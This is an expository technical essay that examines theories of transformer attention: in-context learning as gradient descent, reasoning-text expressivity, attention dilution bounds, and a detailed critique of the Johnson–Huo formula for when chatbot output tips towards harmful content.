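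von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single layer of linearised attention could do this. Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a numerical label yᵢ, and the task is to predict the label of a new input x. A linear model predicts w · x for some vector of weights w. Start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with step size η. The new weights and the resulting prediction are

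$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w\cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i\cdot x)\,y_i$$

The second formula is linearised attention. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys, and their labels are the values. Each label's weight is the raw dot product of its key with the query. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random problems of this kind, its learned weights matched the construction. They proposed that transformers in general learn from context this way, but expected their results on linearised attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

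The derivation removed the softmax, and an example shows how much this changes the result. Let the true rule be y = 2x₁ + x₂, with examples (1, 1) → 3 and (1, −1) → 1, and let the new input be (2, 1). Its dot products with the example inputs are 3 and 1, so with η = 1 the linear layer outputs ½(3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 5, the correct value. The table compares this output with that of a softmax head that averages the same two labels, both for these inputs and with every input doubled.

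| Prompt | Correct answer | Linearised attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| All inputs doubled | 10 | 40 | 6.0 |

Linearised attention overshoots fourfold on the doubled inputs because it multiplies inputs by inputs. The softmax head makes a different error because its answer is a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, so it can never exceed the largest one. A full softmax layer could do better by combining several heads and rescaling their output, but it would not carry out the simple gradient step in the formula.

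The overshoot is an instance of a failure that *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) derives for the linear model. If Λ is the matrix describing how widely the inputs vary in each direction, one gradient step yields roughly xᵀΛw instead of the correct xᵀw. Training can find a matrix that cancels Λ for the training inputs, but that matrix stays the same when the input distribution changes. The paper proves that a trained linear layer tolerates several kinds of change in the task but not a change in the distribution of inputs. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not remove this weakness.

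They then restored the missing parts. Larger transformers with nonlinear layers performed better on shifted inputs, especially after training on varied prompts. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports an improvement from varied training. But in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), a trained transformer worked only to some extent when the researchers halved or doubled the inputs, and did not work with much larger changes. The weakness predicted by the linear theory is therefore real, but it is less severe and easier to reduce through training than the theory implied.

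All these transformers learned from regression problems, whereas a chatbot learns from text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in LLaMA-7B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They compared giving the model examples in its prompt with training it on those examples by gradient descent. The two methods differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The formula above predicts no sensitivity to order, because its sum is the same in any order. The mismatch does not rule the theory out, because a model could run gradient descent on some small internal problem, which would look quite unlike retraining all of its weights.

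Some theorists have put the softmax back into the mathematics. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises the original account for depending on linearised attention, regression tasks, and tokens that join each input to its label. It shows that a softmax layer's output equals the prediction of a different model trained by gradient descent on transformed inputs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a related account, called kernel gradient descent, for classification. These versions remove the most obvious objection, but a description that fits any softmax layer does not predict which questions a chatbot will get wrong. Testing such a theory on a deployed model also requires a claim about what training makes the layer learn.

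### Auditing the assumptions against current models

Whether an assumption holds depends on the model, and designs have changed since researchers proved many of these theorems. The table compares common assumptions with published designs.

| Assumption | Models that depart from it | Likely effect on theories |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices leave vectors unchanged | All standard trained transformers | Similar tokens need not attend to each other |
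| Queries and keys keep their natural lengths | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalise them | Limits how large scores can be, as many dilution theorems assume |
| Attention weights add up to one | gpt-oss lets a head attend to nothing | Output can shrink as well as average |
| The sharpness of the softmax is the same at every length | Llama 4 sharpens attention in long inputs | Counteracts dilution |
| Every token attends to all earlier text | gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer use windows in many layers; DeepSeek-V3.2 selects a limited number of tokens | Fewer tokens compete for attention |
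| Every layer uses softmax attention | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use linear variants in three layers out of four | Softmax theorems cover only part of the model |
| Normalisation follows the addition to the residual stream | GPT-2, gpt-oss and Llama normalise before each layer | Tokens converge much more slowly |

A theory can still apply when a model departs from its assumptions. Normalising queries and keys makes theorems about attention dilution more applicable, because these theorems often assume that scores stay within fixed limits. The extra term in gpt-oss breaks an assumption of the rank-collapse proof, but tokens that already point the same way would still do so, because the term changes only the length of a head's output.

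Even a change that counteracts the proposed cause may leave the failure in place. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. They measured dilution by attention entropy, which rises as a head spreads its weight more widely. Sharpening the softmax as texts grew longer cut the drift in entropy at 64,000 tokens from 2.6 to 1.3 nats and partly restored the models' ability to find information. But steady entropy did not ensure retrieval in a sparse design called Native Sparse Attention (NSA). At 32,000 tokens, NSA's entropy had drifted by 0.22 nats, compared with 1.66 for full attention, yet NSA found a single hidden item in only 25% of tests, compared with 75% for full attention. As texts grew longer, NSA became much less likely to rank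 the passage with the answer first, so a head can concentrate its attention on the wrong text.

Hybrid models change which theorems are relevant. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5, for example, keeps a matrix S as its memory of the text. Leaving out the gate that makes old information fade, the layer updates S for each new key k and value v by

$$S \leftarrow S - \eta\,(Sk - v)\,k^{T}$$

This is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between Sk, the value the memory returns for k, and the correct value v. These layers therefore perform gradient descent by design. They take one step per token, so the order of the examples can affect the result. But the keys and values come from learned matrices, so the layer may be fitting something quite different from the examples a user typed. Theorems about softmax attention apply directly only to the remaining quarter of the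 layers.

Outsiders cannot complete this audit for the most widely used chatbots, because the developers of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose whether they use sparse attention, linear layers or a modified softmax. Researchers can check a theory that depends on one of these choices against open models, but they have to guess at the design to apply it to a closed one. A theory that holds under every row of the table requires less guesswork.

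### Restoring the reasoning text

Many impossibility theorems assume that the model answers in a single pass. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question, and therefore stays within TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits. Reasoning text removes this restriction because each new pass takes the tokens already written as input. If a 36-layer model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, the computation can run through 36,000 layers in sequence.

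Suppose somebody shuffles five objects many times and asks for their final order. Theorists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, so a transformer should fail to solve it in a single pass once the list of shuffles is long enough. If the model writes down the current order after every shuffle, each step is easy because it needs only the last order and the next shuffle. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of proofs that transformers with reasoning text can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A limit proved for one pass therefore does not carry over to a model that reasons in writing, though it still applies to each step of that reasoning and to answers the model gives immediately.

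Those proofs concern only expressivity. Kraus and colleagues asked what a model can learn if it must also succeed on inputs longer than those seen in training. They used C-RASP, a small programming language limited to operations such as counting and looking a fixed distance back. Other researchers had proved, for an idealised learner, that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express. Kraus and colleagues proved that any problem whose reasoning text a C-RASP program can generate is in TC⁰. So with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the guarantee of length generalisation covers only problems that a single pass could already express.

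Some tasks within that limit still become easier. To decide whether 1101 contains an even number of ones, the program alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones. Since 1101 has three ones, the program writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. The method works at any length because it needs only counting.

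Harder problems require the model to copy long stretches of text repeatedly and to find the most recent value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues avoid both requirements by changing the format of the reasoning. They give every storage location its own label, a "signpost" token, and record changes instead of values. The model can then find the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest entry. If a variable starts at 2 and the text records "2 to 5", "5 to 2" and "2 to 7", the current value is 7, because the variable has entered 7 once more than it has left it. With an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, though this again assumes the idealised learner.

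In experiments, small transformers trained on parity, Boolean formulas and permutations failed on longer problems with ordinary reasoning text and did better with the new format. Prompts based on the same ideas improved the answers of three pretrained models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B. This is better evidence for deployed models than the theorem, which does not give the length at which failure begins. The theorem formally applies to real vocabularies because they are finite, but the 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss could give a separate label to each of far more items than most problems contain.

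A theory of failure in a reasoning model has to cover the whole process of writing and rereading, including how many steps a problem takes, whether the model can complete each step in one pass, and whether it has learned a format that keeps working as the text grows. Showing that the model cannot compute the answer in a single pass does not establish any of these.

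## Recomputing a single-head formula and its evidence

Johnson and Huo's formula for the tipping point of a single attention head is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. The two physicists published several versions of it between April 2025 and July 2026, along with tests on open models and an argument that it applies to ChatGPT. The algebra is correct under certain conditions. Most of the difficulties arise in applying the formula to vectors from a real model, where those conditions may not hold.

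### Deriving the formula

The theory sorts everything in a conversation into a few types and gives each type one vector. A is neutral content such as the user's question, B is good content, D is bad content, and C is anything else the user brings in. (The April 2025 paper used G for good and B for bad.) Because the theory leaves out the learned matrices, the same vector serves as query, key and value. At each step the head outputs the type whose vector has the largest dot product with the head's weighted average.

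Suppose the prompt consists of items P₁, P₂ and so on, and the head has already written n pieces of good content. The last piece is B, so B is the query. Each prompt item then gets a weight proportional to exp(Pᵢ·B/T) and each earlier B gets one proportional to exp(B·B/T). T is the effective temperature, a number that divides the attention scores, so a higher T makes the weights more even. The head's output is

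$$c = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot B/T}\,P_i + n\,e^{B\cdot B/T}\,B\right]$$

where Z is the total that makes the weights add up to one. The head keeps producing good content as long as c·B is larger than c·D. Writing out that condition and multiplying by Z gives

$$\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot B/T}\,P_i\cdot(B-D) \;>\; n\,e^{B\cdot B/T}\,B\cdot(D-B)$$

The left side is the lead that the prompt gives to good content, and it stays fixed. The right side grows with every good output if B·D is larger than B·B, meaning that each good output pulls the head towards bad content more than towards good. The head tips when the right side catches up:

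$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot B/T}\,P_i\cdot(B-D)}{e^{B\cdot B/T}\,B\cdot(D-B)}$$

Johnson and Huo published this version in February 2026, with the result rounded up to a whole number. If the prompt already favours bad content, the head produces it at once and n* is zero. If the prompt favours good content and B·D is smaller than B·B, every good output pushes the head further towards good content, so it never tips to bad content.

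In April 2025 Johnson and Huo described the cause as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". The derivation supports only part of that description. Z cancels, so it makes no difference that the weights add up to one. The tipping point depends on how much weight the accumulated good outputs have relative to the prompt. Johnson and Huo gave one numerical example, in which the formula and a simulation of the head both put the tipping point at 10. They explained that the two will always agree because the formula is exact, so the agreement checks the algebra and provides no evidence about language models. They did not test a real model in the April paper.

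### The published example

The February paper illustrates the formula with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), for a conversation with the pattern ACCA. Since A·B is 0.32 and A·D is 0.21, each A favours good content by 0.11. B·B is 0.64 and B·D is 0.72, so each B favours bad content by 0.08. With C = (0.2, 0.2), which points roughly towards D, each C favours bad content by 0.12. At an effective temperature of 1,

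$$n^* = \frac{2(0.11)e^{0.32} - 2(0.12)e^{0.16}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}} = \frac{0.303-0.282}{0.152} = 0.14$$

which rounds up to the published value of 1. Reversing C to (−0.2, −0.2) makes it favour good content instead.

| C | Ratio at T = 1 | Tipping point | Ratio at T = 8 | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.14 | 1 | −0.18 | 0 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 3.34 | 4 | 5.36 | 6 |

Simulating the head one step at a time gives the same four tipping points if its output is limited to good and bad content. The second temperature is relevant because Johnson and Huo tie T to the usual scaling of attention scores. GPT-2's keys have 64 entries, so this scaling divides the scores by 8. At T = 8, the first conversation produces no good content. The published illustration is legitimate because the division could be absorbed into the lengths of the vectors, but its result depends on that choice.

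The qualitative prediction is more robust than the count. At both temperatures, earlier content that points towards D makes tipping happen sooner, and content that points away from D delays it. The count is sensitive to small changes in the inputs because its denominator is the difference between two similar numbers, 0.72 and 0.64. The next table keeps T at 1 and C at (−0.2, −0.2) and changes only the first entry of D.

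| D | Ratio | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.5) | 3.34 | 4 |
| (0.85, 0.5) | 7.19 | 8 |
| (0.81, 0.5) | 37.96 | 38 |
| (0.80, 0.5) | none | never |

Changing one entry by about 11% turns an early failure into no failure. Forecasting when a real model will tip would therefore require measuring the vectors to within a few percent and knowing that a single vector adequately represents "bad content".

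The same arithmetic applies to a claim Johnson and Huo made to the general public in the April paper, that saying "please" to a chatbot has a negligible effect on tipping. They reason that polite words are nearly at right angles to both good and bad content, so these words add nothing to the numerator. That follows if the angle is exactly 90 degrees. But in the first conversation at T = 1, one extra word with the vector (0, 0.08), about a sixth as long as A and at right angles to B, moves the tipping point from 1 to 0. We would need measured vectors, not just the formula, to tell whether polite words have a negligible effect in a chatbot.

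### When delayed tipping is possible

The most worrying case in the theory is delayed tipping, where a run of good answers earns the user's trust before the bad one arrives. It requires B·D to exceed B·B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

$$B\cdot D \le \|B\|\,\|D\|$$

If B and D have the same length, the right side equals B·B, and B·D cannot exceed it, so delayed tipping is impossible for any prompt and temperature. Delayed tipping occurs in the published example only because D is longer than B, at 1.03 against 0.8. Shortening D to 0.8 without changing its direction gives (0.70, 0.39), which lowers B·D to 0.56, and the head then produces good content forever.

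Layer normalisation makes equal lengths a natural first assumption for a transformer. Johnson and Huo report that in practice the lengths fluctuate by 2 to 6%. If D were 6% longer than B, delayed tipping would require the angle between them to be less than about 19 degrees. The average vectors for sentences as similar as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat" may well be that close. Lengths can also differ at the end of the network, where the model compares its final state with one learned vector per token, because those vectors need not be equally long.

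Learned matrices can also make good outputs push the head towards bad content. In a trained head, the value and output matrices turn B into another vector WB before the comparison, and the condition becomes (D − B)·WB > 0. Suppose B = (1, 0) and D = (0, 1), which have equal lengths, and W is the quarter turn that maps B to D. Every good output then pushes the head directly towards bad content. Query and key matrices cannot do this alone, because they change only the attention weights, which stay positive. If the prompt and every B favour good content, any weighted average of them does too.

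The inequality also shows a problem in how the February paper applied the formula. Johnson and Huo rescaled vectors to unit length when they calculated n* for real models, and noted that Cauchy–Schwarz then guarantees a negative denominator. But with a negative denominator, n* is positive only if the numerator is also negative, which means that the prompt already favours bad content and the head produces it immediately.

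A small example shows the reversal. Let B = (1, 0), D = (0.8, 0.6) and A = (0.6, 0.8) be unit vectors, with A as the whole prompt and T = 1. A·D is 0.96 and A·B is 0.6, so the first output is bad. The formula gives 1.21, which rounds up to 2. This is the number of pieces of good content someone would have to insert before the head switched from bad to good, not the number of good outputs before tipping.

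This affects one of the February paper's main confirmations. For the question "Are vaccines dangerous?", Johnson and Huo report that in GPT-2 A·D exceeds A·B, that the predicted tipping point is 4, and that GPT-2 did begin with safe content before turning harmful. But by their own derivation, when A·D exceeds A·B the content should be harmful from the start. Three months later, in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) removed the contradiction by predicting immediate tipping whenever the bad content has the larger dot product and using the formula only in the remaining cases.

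### What the tests on open models measured

The February tests covered two versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson and Huo put three loaded questions to each model, about the shape of the Earth, the dangers of vaccines and whether hurting people is fun. For every question they wrote six good phrases and six bad ones, ran them through the model, and averaged the vectors in the next-to-last layer to get B and D. A came from the question. The theory then predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed, and was right in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question.

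Immediate tipping was the outcome in 13 of the 18, however. Somebody who ignored the vectors and always predicted immediate tipping would have been right 72% of the time. Against a coin toss, 16 or more correct out of 18 has a probability of 0.0007. Against the 72% rate, it is

$$\sum_{k=16}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{13}{18}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{5}{18}\right)^{18-k}\approx 0.087$$

A direct comparison on the same 18 cases is even less favourable to the theory. It gained a net three cases over the constant guess, and a sign test on the cases where the two differed gives a p-value between 0.125 and 0.23, depending on which two cases the theory got wrong. Three extra successes are compatible with a useful theory, but chance would also produce them fairly often.

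Johnson and Huo's February paper reports a p-value of 0.031 for each of two questions. This is the probability that six coin tosses all land the same way, and it applies because the difference A·D − A·B was positive in all six models. It is evidence that the models resemble one another, but it doesn't measure whether the predictions came true. The models are also not independent, as the paper acknowledges, because those in the same family share training data and all six faced the same three questions.

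In May, Huo and Johnson added Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, and reported 19 correct out of 21, with a p-value of 0.00011 "against a 50% baseline". Compared with always guessing immediate tipping, that result is significant at the usual 5% level only if immediate tipping makes up less than about 73% of the 21 cases. Its share of the earlier 18 cases was close to that limit. In July they reported the same result again, this time pointing readers to a discussion of class imbalance and dependence between cases.

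Leaving out ambiguous cases raises the score to 18 of 19 in the May paper and to 94% in Johnson and Huo's (2026) version, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*. A theory that identifies its own unreliable cases in advance deserves credit, but the boundary must be drawn consistently. The February paper treats a case as close to the boundary when the difference is near zero and its confidence interval includes zero. It also reports that the interval includes zero for most model-question combinations. After rescaling, the smallest difference for the vaccine question was 0.010, and the paper calls that question's tipping direction robust. The largest difference for a harmless control question about the capital of France was 0.011, which the paper calls negligible.

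These tests check only whether A·D exceeds A·B. That inequality does not include the exponentials, the temperature or the denominator, so even a perfect score would not test the formula for the number of good outputs. The vectors also come from near the end of the network, after almost all the computation is done. Johnson and Huo found that the same inequality gives wrong predictions in the first layer, and they interpret this as a sign that it reflects meaning the model has learned. The result equally suggests that the earlier layers, which the single-head theory omits, determine the output.

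The result may also depend on vector length. The difference between raw dot products was 10 to 100 times larger than the difference between directions alone, because it also reflects how long B and D are. If the bad phrases produce longer vectors, the inequality will tend to predict bad output for any question. Pairing the flat-Earth phrases with an unrelated question would test this. If the sign stayed positive, it would depend mainly on the phrases, not the question.

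In the May paper, the model first writes one token, and the prediction uses the state after that token. Huo and Johnson describe the observed outcome as the first "hit" of the hidden state, so the prediction and the outcome come from the same internal vectors. For immediate tipping, the two may be nearly the same calculation. A separate check avoids this by classifying generated sentences by meaning. In the six smaller models, it agreed with the vector-based classification in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its tokens with "The Earth is flat", so a monitor built on this inequality could raise an alarm over a correct denial.

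### Putting the layers back

Johnson and Huo have made their theory easier to check than most. They publish an explicit formula and code, and they define good and bad content with lists of phrases that anyone can replace. They have also since restored parts that the first version left out.

The May paper tests a complete transformer block, with ten heads, normalisation, an MLP and residual connections. All 50 randomly initialised versions tipped, after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for bare attention. Restoring only the residual connection brought tipping forward to step 2, and normalisation cancelled most of that effect. But the "random" matrices were close to the simple ones in the original theory. For example, the output matrix was the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The experiment therefore shows that small disturbances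 to the matrices do not prevent tipping, but training can change them much more.

The July version by Huo and Johnson has any number of layers. Without normalisation or MLPs, and with identity matrices, the vector at each position is always a mixture of the prompt A and the good content B. The head tips when the share of A in the mixture falls below

$$\frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

With the vectors from the February example, this is 0.08/0.19, or 42%. Each additional layer mixes some of the prompt back in, so depth delays tipping in this model, though beyond some point further layers change little. A share must lie between 0 and 1, and for a prompt that favours good content, the threshold falls in that range only if B·D exceeds B·B. The Cauchy–Schwarz restriction therefore still applies with many layers, because the model still uses the identity matrices that cause it.

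Huo and Johnson also ran GPT-2 itself in three forms: complete, without its MLPs, and without either MLPs or layer normalisation. All three began repeating themselves, which Huo and Johnson take as evidence that attention is enough to cause tipping. They then used 360 prompts to measure how widely attention spreads across tokens. In the deeper layers, it concentrated on a few tokens in both the complete model and the version without MLPs or normalisation. The version that lost only its MLPs spread attention almost evenly.

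That middle result weakens the case for a shared mechanism. Huo and Johnson explain that attention concentrates in the attention-only version because the vectors keep growing. In the complete GPT-2, normalisation prevents this growth, and the concentration comes from learned matrices and the MLPs. Repetition is also a different failure from harmful advice, and a trained network that loses its MLPs without being retrained may repeat itself simply because it is damaged.

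They also forced every token in a single layer to attend only to itself. GPT-2's patterns of repetition changed least when that layer's attention was already concentrated. When its attention was spread out, the output often became one token repeated endlessly. This is good evidence that attention affects repetition in GPT-2, but the experiment does not involve good or bad content, or the formula for n*.

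A related claim is that depth strengthens the single-head effect. The April 2025 paper raised this as a possibility, and in August Johnson and Huo presented it as a result. In their later measurements, the gap between the competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the next-to-last, and by 405 times in a Pythia-12B test. Some of this growth is expected because the residual stream tends to get longer with depth. If all the vectors became 20 times longer, their dot products would grow 400-fold with no change in direction. In the factual control, the growth was only 25-fold, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But the gap in the Pythia test was close to zero in the early layers, and dividing by a number near zero can make almost any later value look enormous. The July paper refers readers to an analysis that treats length and direction separately,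 which is the right way to settle the question.

### An independent test in GPT-2

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) examined a companion theory from Huo and Johnson's *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), which treats tokens like interacting magnetic spins. They replaced the toy version's identity matrices with GPT-2's learned ones, which answers the most obvious objection to that version. For each of GPT-2's 144 heads, they calculated how strongly that head alone should favour a correct word over a wrong one on 20 factual prompts, and compared the result with the whole model's preference.

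The best head had a correlation of about −0.70, which Bhattacharjee and Lee present as strong evidence for the theory. The negative sign means that the head tended to push against the model's final preference. They interpret it as an "antagonistic" head, but a theory is easier to confirm if a strong correlation of either sign counts as support. A bigger problem is that this head was selected from 144. With 20 prompts, a correlation of that size has a p-value of roughly 0.0007 for one head chosen beforehand, but about 0.1 after multiplying by 144 to account for the selection. A fresh set of prompts would show whether the correlation holds.

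They also switched off heads to test for causation, on a prompt where GPT-2 wrongly scored "omnivores" above "herbivores" as a description of cows. The right word's score minus the wrong word's was −0.85. Switching off the selected head changed this difference to −0.88, while switching off a control head with little predictive value changed it to −1.72. They write in the abstract that such experiments confirm a causal link, but conclude in the body of the paper that the output depends on many heads working together. The second conclusion fits the data better and counts against using a single head to represent the model.

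### From small models to ChatGPT

No outsider can measure the vectors inside ChatGPT, so the extension to production models relies on the text they produce. In the February paper, Johnson and Huo use *Fake Friend*, a 2025 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers sent each of 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The rate was 44% for self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders.

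Johnson and Huo match four features of these results to the formula and call this a non-trivial test with four independent predictions. Harm rates differ between subjects, as the dot products would. Adding suitable context gets around refusals, harmful content leads to more harmful content, and some prompts give mixed results when repeated. But the same four features would follow from nearly any account of a chatbot whose answers depend on the topic and the conversation. None of the four involves a calculated n*, and the study counted harmful responses instead of the good output that came before them.

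The May paper also takes eight prompts from the study's published cases, measures their vectors in Pythia-12B and finds that all eight lean towards bad content, with a p-value of 0.004. If these prompts appear in the study because they led to harmful answers, always predicting harm would also score eight out of eight. The vectors also come from Pythia, which is a different model with different training.

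Its largest data set comes from Stanford researchers, who collected conversations from 19 people reporting psychological harm from chatbots. Across 207,443 chatbot messages, Johnson and Huo found that the share of earlier bad content predicted the next message well, with an odds ratio of 4.7. A bad user message immediately beforehand had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length had almost no effect. They argue that this ordering follows from the formula they posted 11 months before the data appeared, and that only their account predicts it.

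Comparing odds ratios in this way makes sense only if the predictors are on comparable scales, and a share of a whole conversation is not obviously comparable to one message. A simpler explanation could be that some conversations concern delusions throughout and others do not, which would make past bad content predict future bad content without any tipping. The April 2025 formula made a stronger prediction, that output stays bad permanently after tipping. In the Stanford data, the correlation between one chatbot message and the next was 0.09. This was clearly higher than in shuffled conversations, so bad messages do cluster, but chatbots evidently leave the bad state often.

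### The legal application

In March 2026, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, including Huo and Johnson, used the formula in a legal argument. Their paper, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They argue that such fabrication is partly deterministic, and therefore a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch.

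Their simulated brief has the pattern ACCA. A now represents the facts of the case, B valid legal reasoning, C the unsettled legal question and D a fabricated precedent. The head outputs two As, then six Bs, then D. Their step-by-step arithmetic is correct, but the vectors come from the February paper's general illustration, with new labels and an added zero. No one measured them from legal text, so the six sound paragraphs before the fabrication are not evidence about a real brief.

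The example also contradicts the conclusion Restrepo and colleagues draw from it, that the unsettled question (C) is the main destabilising element and drags the head towards fabrication. With both Cs in the prompt, the head first fabricates at its ninth output. Without them, it gives two Bs and fabricates at its third. The C they chose is (−0.2, −0.2), which points away from D. Their general formula doesn't support the conclusion either, because it assumes that C is at right angles to the other vectors, and such a C has no effect on the tipping point. Applied to the four As in the conversation, the formula predicts four good outputs, two fewer than their own simulation.

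Very little of the legal argument needs the formula. Restrepo and colleagues say that courts can already punish lawyers who file unverified citations, and that the strongest conclusion rests on existing professional duties. Well-publicised cases of invented citations are enough to make the risk foreseeable. The advice to check every citation, even after a long run of correct ones, is sound whether or not there is a tipping point.

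The formula would matter in a harder case, such as a claim that a developer could have calculated when its model would fabricate and should have installed a warning. Restrepo and colleagues mention that defective-design claims are beginning to reach algorithmic products. To support such a claim, an expert would need vectors from the model that wrote the brief, which for a closed model means getting access from its developer. The expert would also have to record predictions before the model writes, test them on many briefs, and report how often they fail compared with warning every time. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), American federal courts have considered whether an expert's method has been tested and what its known error rate is.

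With the vectors in the legal example, D·D is 1.06 and D·B is 0.72, so once the head outputs one fabricated precedent, it keeps outputting them. Real filings already allow an easy first test of this prediction. If chatbot-written briefs often return to genuine authorities after a false one, the single-head account in its present form is wrong about them.

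## Turning a limit theorem about attention into numbers

The tipping formula gives a number to compare with a model's output. Theorems about attention dilution usually give only a limit, so the reader has to work out the context length at which the weight on the relevant text becomes too small to use.

### The dilution bound

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove the limit in a few lines. Suppose a head computes n attention scores, all between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and call the spread between them δ. In the softmax formula for a token's weight, the numerator is at most e^M and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^m, so

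$$\text{weight} \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

An attention weight can't exceed one, so the bound only restricts it once n exceeds e^δ. For a spread of δ = 10, that threshold is about 22,000 tokens. The bound then caps the weight at 17% for 128,000 tokens and at 2.2% for a million. For a spread of 20, the bound has no effect until about 485 million tokens.

A second theorem extends the result to deep models. If the vocabulary is finite and every layer is a continuous function, the vectors stay within fixed limits at any length, and so do the scores. Every head that covers the whole text must therefore disperse eventually. The theorem does not give a value for δ, and Veličković and colleagues note that a value based on the largest numbers a computer can store would be too loose to be useful. They instead measured the spread in two of Google's open models, on a program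 of about 4,000 tokens.

| Heads | Spread δ | Bound applies above | Largest possible weight at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, average spread | 5.69 | 296 tokens | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2B, widest spread | 14.78 | 2.6 million tokens | no limit |
| Gemma 7B, average spread | 5.82 | 337 tokens | 8.4% |
| Gemma 7B, widest spread | 32.74 | about 170 trillion tokens | no limit |

A head with the average spread cannot concentrate on one token even in a text this short, but the bound will never constrain the head with the widest spread. If a model finds a fact through a few sharp heads, the average spread is the wrong number to put into the bound.

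The measured spread can also grow with length, because a longer text contains more extreme scores. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, point out that if scores are independent draws from a bell curve, their expected spread grows with the square root of log n. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million would then raise a spread of 5.7 to about 7.3. Some position encodings remove the limit on the spread. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score in proportion to the token's distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per token and otherwise equal scores, the most recent token keeps 39% of the weight however long the text becomes.

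### How far ahead the relevant token must be

The bound covers the most favourable case for a single token. For a more typical case, suppose one relevant token has a score Δ above n distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

This equals one half when Δ is the natural logarithm of n.

| Distractors | Weight if Δ = 10 | Δ for half the weight | Δ for 90% of the weight |
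|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 128,000 | 15% | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

A lead of 10 is ample for a thousand tokens but too small for a million. A head can handle a thousand times as much text by doubling its lead, and the mathematics doesn't prevent a model from learning to do this. The danger is greatest for a model trained only on short texts, where a lead of 7 was enough.

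Real distractors' scores vary. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the relevant token needs an extra lead of about σ²/2 over their average, or 2 when σ is 2. Near matches have a much larger effect. If ten other tokens fit the query as well as the relevant token, the relevant token's weight cannot exceed one eleventh, however long the context is.

### Why a small weight can still give the right answer

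The next layer receives the weighted average of the value vectors, and a token with little weight can still dominate that average. Suppose one entry of each value vector records an answer. The relevant token's entry is +1, and a million distractors have independent random entries of typical size 1. With a lead of 10, the relevant token contributes 0.022 to the average. The random entries mostly cancel, leaving about 0.001, so the signal is 22 times as large as the noise. The two would be equal at a lead of 6.9, which is half the 13.8 the token needs to hold half the weight.

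This works only if the distractors are unrelated. If they lean towards the wrong answer by an average of only 0.03, they outweigh the relevant token. Dilution is therefore most dangerous when the rest of the text consistently points to something false or irrelevant.

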